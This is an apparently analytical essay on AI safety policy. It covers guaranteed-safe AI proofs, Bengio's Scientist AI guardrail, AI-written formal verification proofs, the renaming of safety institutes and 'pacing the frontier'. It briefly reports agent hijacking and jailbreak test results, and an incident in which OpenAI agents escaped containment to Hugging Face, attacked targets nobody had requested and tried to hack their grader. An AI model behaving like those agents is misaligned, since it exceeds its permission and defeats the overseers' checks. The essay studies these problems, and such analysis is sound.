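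Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is no world model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1, and a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. They also rank specifications, up to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in all contexts. The insulin example needs only a few measurable quantities, but a specification for a chatbot that never gives harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a model of what users do with the advice.

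The word "guaranteed" also covers promises of very different strength. The strongest is a formal proof that the system always meets its specification. The definition allows an estimated limit on the probability of harm, provided the estimate becomes correct as computing power grows. This is much weaker in practice, because a user may not know how much is enough.

### When the model of the world is wrong

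A proof about the insulin pump holds only for the patient described in the world model. If the modellers forgot that alcohol can lower blood sugar for hours, the patient could fall into a coma even if the proof was flawless. The specification can also leave something out. The one above doesn't mention very high blood sugar, which can also kill, so a pump that gave almost no insulin could satisfy it.

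Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system proved safe within the model is safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

This reply is correct, but it requires a very low chance of error. Suppose the pump makes one decision a minute, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most one in a million each time. Over the 525,600 decisions in a year, the guarantee is only about 59 per cent. A 99 per cent guarantee would require a chance of error below about one in 52 million per decision, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish such a figure for a human patient.

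Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, the researchers suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. But if the range includes eating nothing all day and drinking heavily, very few doses can be proved safe. The designers would then have to choose between a pump that rarely gives a dose and a narrower range that the patient's behaviour might fall outside.

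Another reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would need an accurate model of the world, which would show that accurate models are possible. This is only partly convincing, because a hostile AI needs just one plan that works, while a verifier's model has to be right about every plan the AI might try. The AI's model might also be impossible for people to read.

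Their final reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is useful because a doctor who can read the pump's assumptions may notice that they leave out alcohol. But the reply doesn't show that the assumptions will be accurate enough, especially for an AI that can affect almost anything.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

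The British research agency ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency) funds *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme based on these ideas. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, succeeded him.

The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". ARIA set aside £18 million to train specialised AI for this purpose.

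ARIA abandoned that part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that he would probably have selected no team, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary abilities soon. ARIA moved the money into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

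In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and hardware. Dalrymple remains an adviser.

These decisions were probably sensible, and ARIA explained them publicly. But the programme has kept its name while its purpose has changed a lot. It was originally meant to use proofs to constrain powerful AI, and it now mainly uses AI to produce proofs about other systems, although one aim of the cybersecurity projects is to contain AI agents. Someone who knew only the name and the budget could easily think Britain was spending £59 million on guaranteeing the safety of AI itself.

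### Bengio's Scientist AI

The phrase "safe by design" is now most closely associated with Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. In June 2025, he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop "safe-by-design AI systems" (LawZero, 2025). Its main project is Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) had described that February.

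Most leading companies are building agents, AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions. Bengio thinks highly capable agents are dangerous because almost any goal gives them a reason to preserve themselves and gain power. Scientist AI, the non-agentic system he proposes, would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. It would learn many competing theories about the world, weight each by how well it fits the evidence, and answer questions with probabilities.

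It would also treat texts as evidence about their writers. If the training data includes the sentence "this drug is harmless", the system should learn that somebody wrote it and separately estimate whether it is true. Current language models learn mainly to continue text as people would, so they can pick up human habits of deception.

Even a system that only makes predictions can influence events. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause a bank run and so come true. The researchers would therefore ask some questions about an imaginary world in which nobody reads the answer. They would also train the system on fixed data, with no reward for what happens afterwards, and give it no memory between questions.

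One proposed use is as a guardrail for other companies' agents. As Bengio describes it in *Introducing LawZero*, the guardrail estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability exceeds a limit.

Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's computers wants to delete an old backup to free space, and the hospital has set a limit of 1 per cent for serious harm. The predictor considers three theories:

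| Theory | Probability | Chance of serious harm if true | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup is a duplicate | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| It is the only copy of some patient records | 8% | 20% | 1.6% |
| The agent is hiding evidence of its own mistake | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |

The total is about 2.9 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have estimated 0.1 per cent and allowed it. If an engineer then finds a complete second copy, the three probabilities might change to 99.5, 0.3 and 0.2 per cent. That would lower the estimated risk to about 0.28 per cent, and the guardrail would allow the deletion.

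Somebody still has to choose the limit, and a limit for single actions can be misleading. If an agent takes 1,000 independent actions, each within the limit but with a 0.5 per cent chance of serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm is over 99 per cent. Keeping the total risk at 1 per cent would require a limit of about 0.001 per cent per action.

The hospital would also need evidence that the predictor's probabilities are right. It could check forecasts of common events, such as lost files, against what happens. The forecasts that matter most to Bengio are of catastrophes, which are too rare to check this way.

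### A paper that uses both senses

Bengio and colleagues state in their summary that Scientist AI "is trustworthy and safe by design". They use the phrase in the structural sense, since they argue that a system without goals has no reason to deceive anyone. They also argue that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer by bringing it closer to the single correct solution to its training.

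Later in the same paper, they write that their proposal relies on Scientist AI being "explicitly trained to be non-agentic". This is closer to the practice sense, because training a system to have a property does not guarantee that it will have it. They do not expect agency to emerge, but say more research is needed. They add that some of the dangers of agents could return if people ask the system for plans of action.

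One of their arguments is that hidden instructions are unlikely because their method favours short theories. Every extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial probability, so adding ten bits of hidden instructions would make that probability 1,024 times lower. But this applies to an ideal calculation that takes too much computation to perform exactly. The real system would use a neural network to approximate it, and whether the network would have the same protection is an open question.

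The phrase "safe by design" applies even more loosely to the paper's short-term proposal. Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models as guardrails, which they acknowledge would not be perfectly reliable. These guardrails may be useful, but they have the same opaque structure as the systems they check. A reader who remembers only the phrase could assume they come with guarantees that nobody has offered.

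The shift is more noticeable in publicity. On its home page, LawZero describes Scientist AI as still in development, then says in the present tense that it "offers the strong safety guarantees" needed to prevent catastrophes.

### Money and results

LawZero launched with 15 staff and US$30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By August 2025 it had raised more than US$35 million, including a grant from the Gates Foundation (Hemmadi, 2025). NVIDIA donated computing resources to it in July 2026 (LawZero, 2026).

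Governments then pledged much larger sums. In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that used the phrase "safe-by-design AI systems" and named LawZero (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September, the two countries committed up to C$300 million to LawZero (LawZero, 2026). The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a partnership on Canadian computing infrastructure (Soltys, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026).

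The phrase came before the funding, and two governments copied it into an official text. This is stronger evidence of influence than most named principles have. But Bengio is one of the world's most cited scientists, and both governments also wanted AI that did not depend on foreign companies, so they might have funded LawZero under another name. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also told The Logic that safety research "must evolve alongside capability", which is close to the aim of the AI-45° Law, so he was not relying on a single formula.

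Scientific results are at an earlier stage. LawZero lists three pieces of work on its research page, none of which demonstrates a working Scientist AI. One is the original proposal, and another is a non-technical overview in which a "neutral estimator" checks the ideas of a more creative generator. The third is an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity at one sentence and found that the models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This could matter for safety if models can use similar signals to notice that they are being trained.

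In January 2026, Bengio said in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) that he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. He admitted that few of the researchers who worry about catastrophic risks shared this view. Given his record, his confidence is some evidence that he is right, but the governments are funding a research plan rather than a tested safeguard.

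### What has been proved so far

Ordinary software has provided the clearest structural guarantees. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program random data to check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that Anthropic and Theorem automatically converted these tests into mathematical statements. A fuzz test can show only that a program survived the inputs it was given, but Claude proved that it would survive every input up to 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could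 not have covered them all.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. Nobody had to read them, because a small, trusted program called a proof checker can confirm each step. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a serious one in a widely used library for reading XML files. For comparison, Anthropic notes that verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years.

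These proofs have the three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI:

| | Insulin pump | Scientist AI as a guardrail | October 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | How one patient's blood sugar responds | Many weighted theories learned from data | One type of processor running Linux |
| Specification | Low risk of dangerously low blood sugar | Estimated probability of harm below a limit | No crash, memory error or failed internal check |
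| Verifier | A program that produces a certificate | A neural network's estimate | A proof checker |
| Status | Invented example | Proposal | Completed for 239 entry points |

The guarantee is strong but narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that it covers 239 specified entry points to the libraries and applies to a modelled RISC-V processor, a type that few personal computers use. It also doesn't ensure correct output, so a library that decoded every photograph upside down would pass as long as it didn't crash.

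Researchers are already overcoming some of these limits. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are far more common in personal computers and servers. Like Anthropic and Theorem, Leip's team worked on the compiled program that the computer runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions.

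Making proofs easier to produce helps less with choosing what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the main difficulty is now writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but warns that "formally verified systems can still have bugs". Ammann agrees that as proofs multiply, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and ARIA is funding tools to help people audit them. These writers all work on formal verification or fund it, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its limits.

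The October results also apply only to the software Claude examined, not to Claude itself. Memory errors can be defined exactly, but nobody has an agreed definition of deception or harm that a proof checker could use. The closest application to AI safety is probably verifying the software that confines a model during tests. Engineers could try to prove that a program inside a test environment can send data out only through approved channels. That kind of protection failed when OpenAI's model reached Hugging Face in July. Such a proof would hold regardless of the model's goals, but it would not stop the model from persuading an employee to open another channel.

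## 2025: replacing the word "safety" in government

In 2025, the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their institutes for testing advanced AI. An international network of such institutes then did the same. In September 2026, Donald Trump ordered US officials to stop saying "artificial intelligence" at all. Unlike with most named principles, the question here is whether dropping a phrase, rather than adopting one, changed what anybody did.

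### Britain chooses "security"

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. It promised that the institute would explore all the risks of new models, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said its work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with this new exclusion.

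To critics, the new name looked like a gesture towards Washington. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was more worried that the renamed institute's scope no longer included bias. A system that wrongly rejects benefit claims from one ethnic group has failed on safety in the broad sense, but not on security, because nobody has attacked it.

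The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied in effect that little had changed, because its focus had been on security from the start.

### Did the British institute's work change?

| | As the AI Safety Institute | As the AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Stated scope | From bias and misinformation to loss of control | Serious risks with security implications, but not bias or freedom of speech |
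| Resources | £100 million for the taskforce it grew out of; about 30 technical staff by May 2024 | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff |
| Research | Misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems, safeguards | Much the same, plus criminal misuse and larger programmes on control and alignment |
| Published tests | Joint tests with the US of one Anthropic and one OpenAI model | Trends across more than 30 models; attacks on simulated company networks |

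Hogarth was mostly right. In February 2024, the institute did publish a finding about bias in an image generator, which produced mostly non-white faces when asked for "a poor white person". But its joint tests with the US later that year covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards, so bias was already marginal when Kyle excluded it.

The institute still studied AI systems that are dangerous in themselves, despite a broader worry that a "security" institute would study only people who misuse AI. Its research agenda, published in May 2025, included models that escape human control, ways to confine untrusted models, and alignment, which means giving a model the aims its developers intended. Alignment is far from conventional security, yet that July the institute launched an international fund for alignment research with £15 million, which later grew to £27 million.

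The institute also kept studying effects on society that are hard to call security questions. In December 2025, its researchers and their colleagues published an experiment in *Science*, with nearly 77,000 participants, on how well chatbots change people's political opinions. The institute's first report on trends in frontier AI, published the same month, found that a third of British respondents had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year.

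The UK AI Security Institute tested models' hacking ability both before and after its name changed. In late 2023, the best models completed under a tenth of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by 2025 they completed about half. In December 2026, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, provided no active defenders and, through a setup error, given the models extra access at the start. Even so, a government anxious to please the AI industry would not have chosen this result, so the report is reasonable evidence that the institute still publishes bad news. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the name, since the institute would have run the same test under its old one.

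The British case is therefore almost the reverse of decoupling, since the government dropped a principle and its scientists carried on as before. The new word may have protected the work, because "safety" had become a partisan term in Washington and "security" had not. The main loss is that the institute with the best access to unreleased models no longer has the job of checking whether those models discriminate.

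### America chooses "standards and innovation"

The US AI Safety Institute also dated from November 2023. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and was always smaller than the British institute. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024.

The institute's work began to change before it was renamed. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In March, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to the institute's outside partners and had asked them to help reduce "ideological bias".

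On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security, and said that innovators would no longer be limited by these standards. The complaint was strange because the institute had never had the power to regulate. Its agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, and they stayed in place.

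Lutnick kept the center's core work of testing models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and added two tasks. The center would look for back doors and covert foreign influence in other countries' AI systems, and it would help guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The second task creates a conflict of interest, because if the center found that an American model was dangerous, its results would give foreign regulators a strong argument for regulating it.

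The first large evaluation under the new name, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. One test measured agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows malicious instructions that somebody has hidden in material it reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American agents to follow such instructions. When the testers used a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The center also counted how often each model repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party.

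The institute had already published work on measuring agent hijacking in January 2025, while it still had "safety" in its name. Sorting models by nationality was new, and so was the use of the results, which Lutnick cited as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Dong Ting's complaint that American safety language serves industrial policy fits this evaluation better than it fits responsible scaling. The numbers may still be right, and other testers can check them because DeepSeek publishes its model weights.

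In the American case, the remit changed along with the name, but the new name probably didn't cause this. A new administration had already changed the instructions, and the renaming publicized the change.

### The network drops both words

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. In December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The members said the new name reflected their focus on the science of testing AI.

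The network's new name describes its work more accurately than the old one, because the network had mainly run joint tests. One in July 2025, conducted partly in languages other than English, checked whether AI agents leak data, assist fraud or can carry out cyberattacks. The members could not easily agree on what the tests were for, so naming the network after the tests also spared them a choice between "safety" and "security". Canada and Japan had institutes for "safety", Britain had one for "security", and the American center's name used neither word.

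This is fairly harmless strategic ambiguity, and it kept the United States involved, but it lowers expectations. A measurement network has arguably finished its job when it publishes a result, so outsiders have less basis for criticising it than they would a safety network if it discovers a danger and does nothing about it.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The British institute's old and new names, "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute", are usually both translated into Chinese as 人工智能安全研究所, because the word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. The same word appears in the Chinese terms for "seat belt" and "national security". Chinese writers who need the distinction have to add an explanation or choose a less common word.

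Translators into English have to choose each time. The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, has an official English text, and its translators chose differently within a few lines:

| Chinese | Literal sense | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能**安全**治理框架 | AI *anquan* governance framework | AI **Safety** Governance Framework |
| 发展和**安全**并重 | equal weight on development and *anquan* | equal emphasis on development and **security** |
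| 人工智能**安全**风险 | AI *anquan* risks | AI **safety** risks |
| 认知域**安全**风险 | *anquan* risks in the cognitive domain | Cognitive risks |

The translators used the standard English version of an official formula in the second row and the term that foreign AI researchers would recognise in the title. They left the word out of the last row. English readers therefore see a document about safety with a passing reference to security, while Chinese readers see one subject throughout.

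That subject covers more than most Western researchers mean by AI safety. The "cognitive risks" include using AI for "cognitive warfare", such as spreading false news to interfere in another country's politics. China's rules for public chatbots, which also come under *anquan*, require their output to uphold "core socialist values".

Suppose diplomats draft the sentence "The two governments will cooperate on AI safety". It translates easily into Chinese, and both delegations can sign it. An American official may expect joint tests of whether models help people make biological weapons. A Chinese official may expect these too, but can also raise chatbots that spread politically forbidden content, because the Chinese wording covers both. If the American side had proposed "security" instead, the Chinese sentence would be the same, but the American public would probably take it to mean a military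 agreement.

So the word makes it easier for China to join statements on AI safety, as it did at Bletchley, but delays the argument over what the statement covers. A list of specific tests would avoid the problem in both languages, because a requirement such as "The model must not give working instructions for making a nerve agent" translates well.

The order of the words can matter as well. The Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association puts development first.

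### "Super intelligence"

Trump made the most ambitious change of vocabulary, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He already disliked the word "artificial" in July 2025, when he said that the technology was "not artificial, it's genius" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). On 22 September 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that all US documents would now say "super intelligence" and that he hoped the rest of the world's would too. A State Department official then told American diplomats to use "SI" in all their remarks and positions.

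Xi Jinping's arrival in Washington the next day was the term's first diplomatic test. Berkowitz reported the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to the term. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the claim came in a fact sheet, which also called the planned talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the incident channel was for "SI incidents".

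The AI item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, matches the American text almost word for word, but uses "AI" wherever the American text uses "SI". None of the eight outcomes is an agreement about terminology.

When reporters asked the ministry about this the same day, a spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of term and that the parties could keep talking "to seek consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This suggests that the two presidents had not already agreed on the term. Trump's own account was also weaker than the fact sheet. He posted that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, as Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported. Most likely, Trump promoted the term,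 Xi was polite about it, and the White House recorded this as agreement. Two days later, another ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was still calling the planned talks an intergovernmental dialogue on *artificial* intelligence, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

The disagreement did no visible harm to the deal. The two governments used different words for the same thing, and both committed to the same dialogue and channel. This differs from the case of *anquan*, a word that two governments can both use while meaning different things.

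### What followed from the term

Trump signed an executive order on 29 September that told the executive branch to use the term "super intelligence" and not to "acknowledge" the term "artificial intelligence". But he defined super intelligence as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. The order also exempted existing rules, contracts and grants, and gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. That deadline passed on 28 November, and on 6 December Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still gave only the definition taken from existing law.

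Officials have mostly complied, though not very consistently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention centres, while the Pentagon used the old term to announce a new project one day after the order, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026). The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

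There is little sign that the term changed any agency's work. The government created a Super Intelligence Task Force, which has issued compliance guidance to companies, but it could have done so under the old name. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI.

The term does work as a signal of loyalty. Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy. On 13 November, while a telecommunications failure had grounded every flight in the country, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be responsible. Mullin first corrected the reporter, perhaps jokingly, saying, "We call it 'SI' around here". Officials were treating the term much like a *tifa*. *Tifa* is also the ordinary Chinese word for a way of putting something, and the foreign ministry happened to use it for Trump's term in the original text of its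 reply, published in CCTV's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). Unlike "SI", which only gives officials a term to use, a Chinese *tifa* usually also gives them some information about policy.

The new usage creates a problem for safety policy because "superintelligence" already had a meaning. Researchers and companies use it for AI that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Such AI may not exist yet, and some people want to prevent it. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban it. The order defines "super intelligence" much more broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition includes spam filters, which nobody wants to ban.

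A bill can define its own terms, so the confusion need not affect legislation. It is more likely to affect public debate, where campaigners who warn about superintelligence now have to explain first that they don't mean the software on a government website. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that Congress would not adopt Trump's usage, except for a frontier model that was close to superintelligence or had reached it.

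## Autumn 2026: "pace the frontier" and the Paris Call

On one Saturday in September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed "pacing the frontier", a phrase for slowing AI development. Trump renamed artificial intelligence the same month. In November, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, a joint text on AI safety that included no promise to slow down.

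### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "pace the frontier" comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July by about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down, but left open whether anyone should use them. Fortune (2026) summarised the request as slowing AI down "if it ever becomes necessary".

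The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In the first of the two games described earlier, common knowledge could be enough to change what developers do. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) placed the companies in the second, where common knowledge alone doesn't help.

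OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety before any chief executive had published a plan, and announced this on 18 August (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Its new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the pause: its model's break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. The title borrowed the word "pacing" from the employees, but the break-in and the evidence about Astra explain the pause much better than that word does.

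### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

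He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

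Only the first step bound Anthropic immediately, and that step doesn't slow anything by itself. Amodei called it the key to verifying any promise about pacing, which makes sense because restraint between rivals lasts only if they can see each other keeping to it. But on 12 September Anthropic had not yet promised any specific restraint for the evaluators to verify.

The second step has a legal problem, which Amodei acknowledged. Rivals who agree to hold back their products may face scrutiny under competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of this scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation on safety. A writer for Lawfare thinks the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause, and quotes a leading company that expected to slow down or pause if its closest rivals verifiably did so too. A company can legally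 say this in public, but it may need the government's permission to arrange a pause with its rivals.

The third step limits how much the other two can achieve. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as the US leads China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He also thought that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If the American lead is shorter than a year, companies in democratic countries cannot gain that much time unless China slows down too.

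Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, and that Altman agreed 90 minutes later. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening, but added that the details needed working through. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the whole thing was either an election stunt or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

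These endorsements did not bind the four leaders to anything or show that they had the same speed in mind. Altman also made a more costly statement that weekend, saying that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

### "Pace" and "pause"

The earlier word was "pause". In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The request does fairly well on the five-part test. It specified who should act, which systems were covered, what to do and when, and it asked for a verifiable pause, though it didn't name anyone to verify it. No leading developer paused. Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company a few months later.

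Amodei thinks the idea "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He argues that the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This point is reasonable for research but weaker for government, since laws and inspectors take years to set up, and the 2023 letter also called for time to do that.

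A pause resembles Schelling's "no gas". A company is either training a more powerful model or it isn't, and an inspector could in principle find out which. Pacing resembles a limit on gas shells with no stated number. Altman said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (quoted in ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept to this, because they can't observe how fast it could otherwise have gone. On 28 September, rahulxyz complained in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (2026) that the companies had released several more models since agreeing to pace, some of which seemed to beat their own earlier results. Those releases were not a breach on Altman's definition, and it is difficult to think of a release that would be.

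In Amodei's own version, risk prevention needs time to "keep up" with capabilities. This is roughly the same idea as the AI-45° Law, without the graph, and it lacks a unit of measurement for the same reason as the law.

The vagueness of "pace" attracted people whom "pause" had repelled. Executives could accept it because it let them keep training and selling models. Even people who want faster progress could accept it. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) summed up their case as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". But Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown even though Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement, so an employee's signature is a poor guide to what the employer will do.

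The word also put off some of the people who had wanted a pause. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, and said the only safe course was to stop the car. In his second essay, Amodei called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

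### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that AI companies should not regulate themselves. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that the law requires those supervisors to be there and that large fines back them up.

Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much from people who have invested in Anthropic, they are hardly independent. If they earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, many will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf thought the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed, more than bank supervision. He added that all of Amodei's proposals would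 benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public.

The point about pay is the strongest because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Karpf is less fair in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since the essay also called on governments to make other companies accept evaluators. But until a legislature requires this, evaluators have access only if a company lets them in. Karpf and Sacks disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy, but they distrusted the essay for much the same reason, that it could lead to rules written to suit its author.

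### Evaluators and other measures

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees the kind of access Amodei had described. *An update on independent evaluators* says that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made the same commitment, and in November *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Unlike most named principles, these arrangements include checks by outsiders, though only within limits that the company has accepted.

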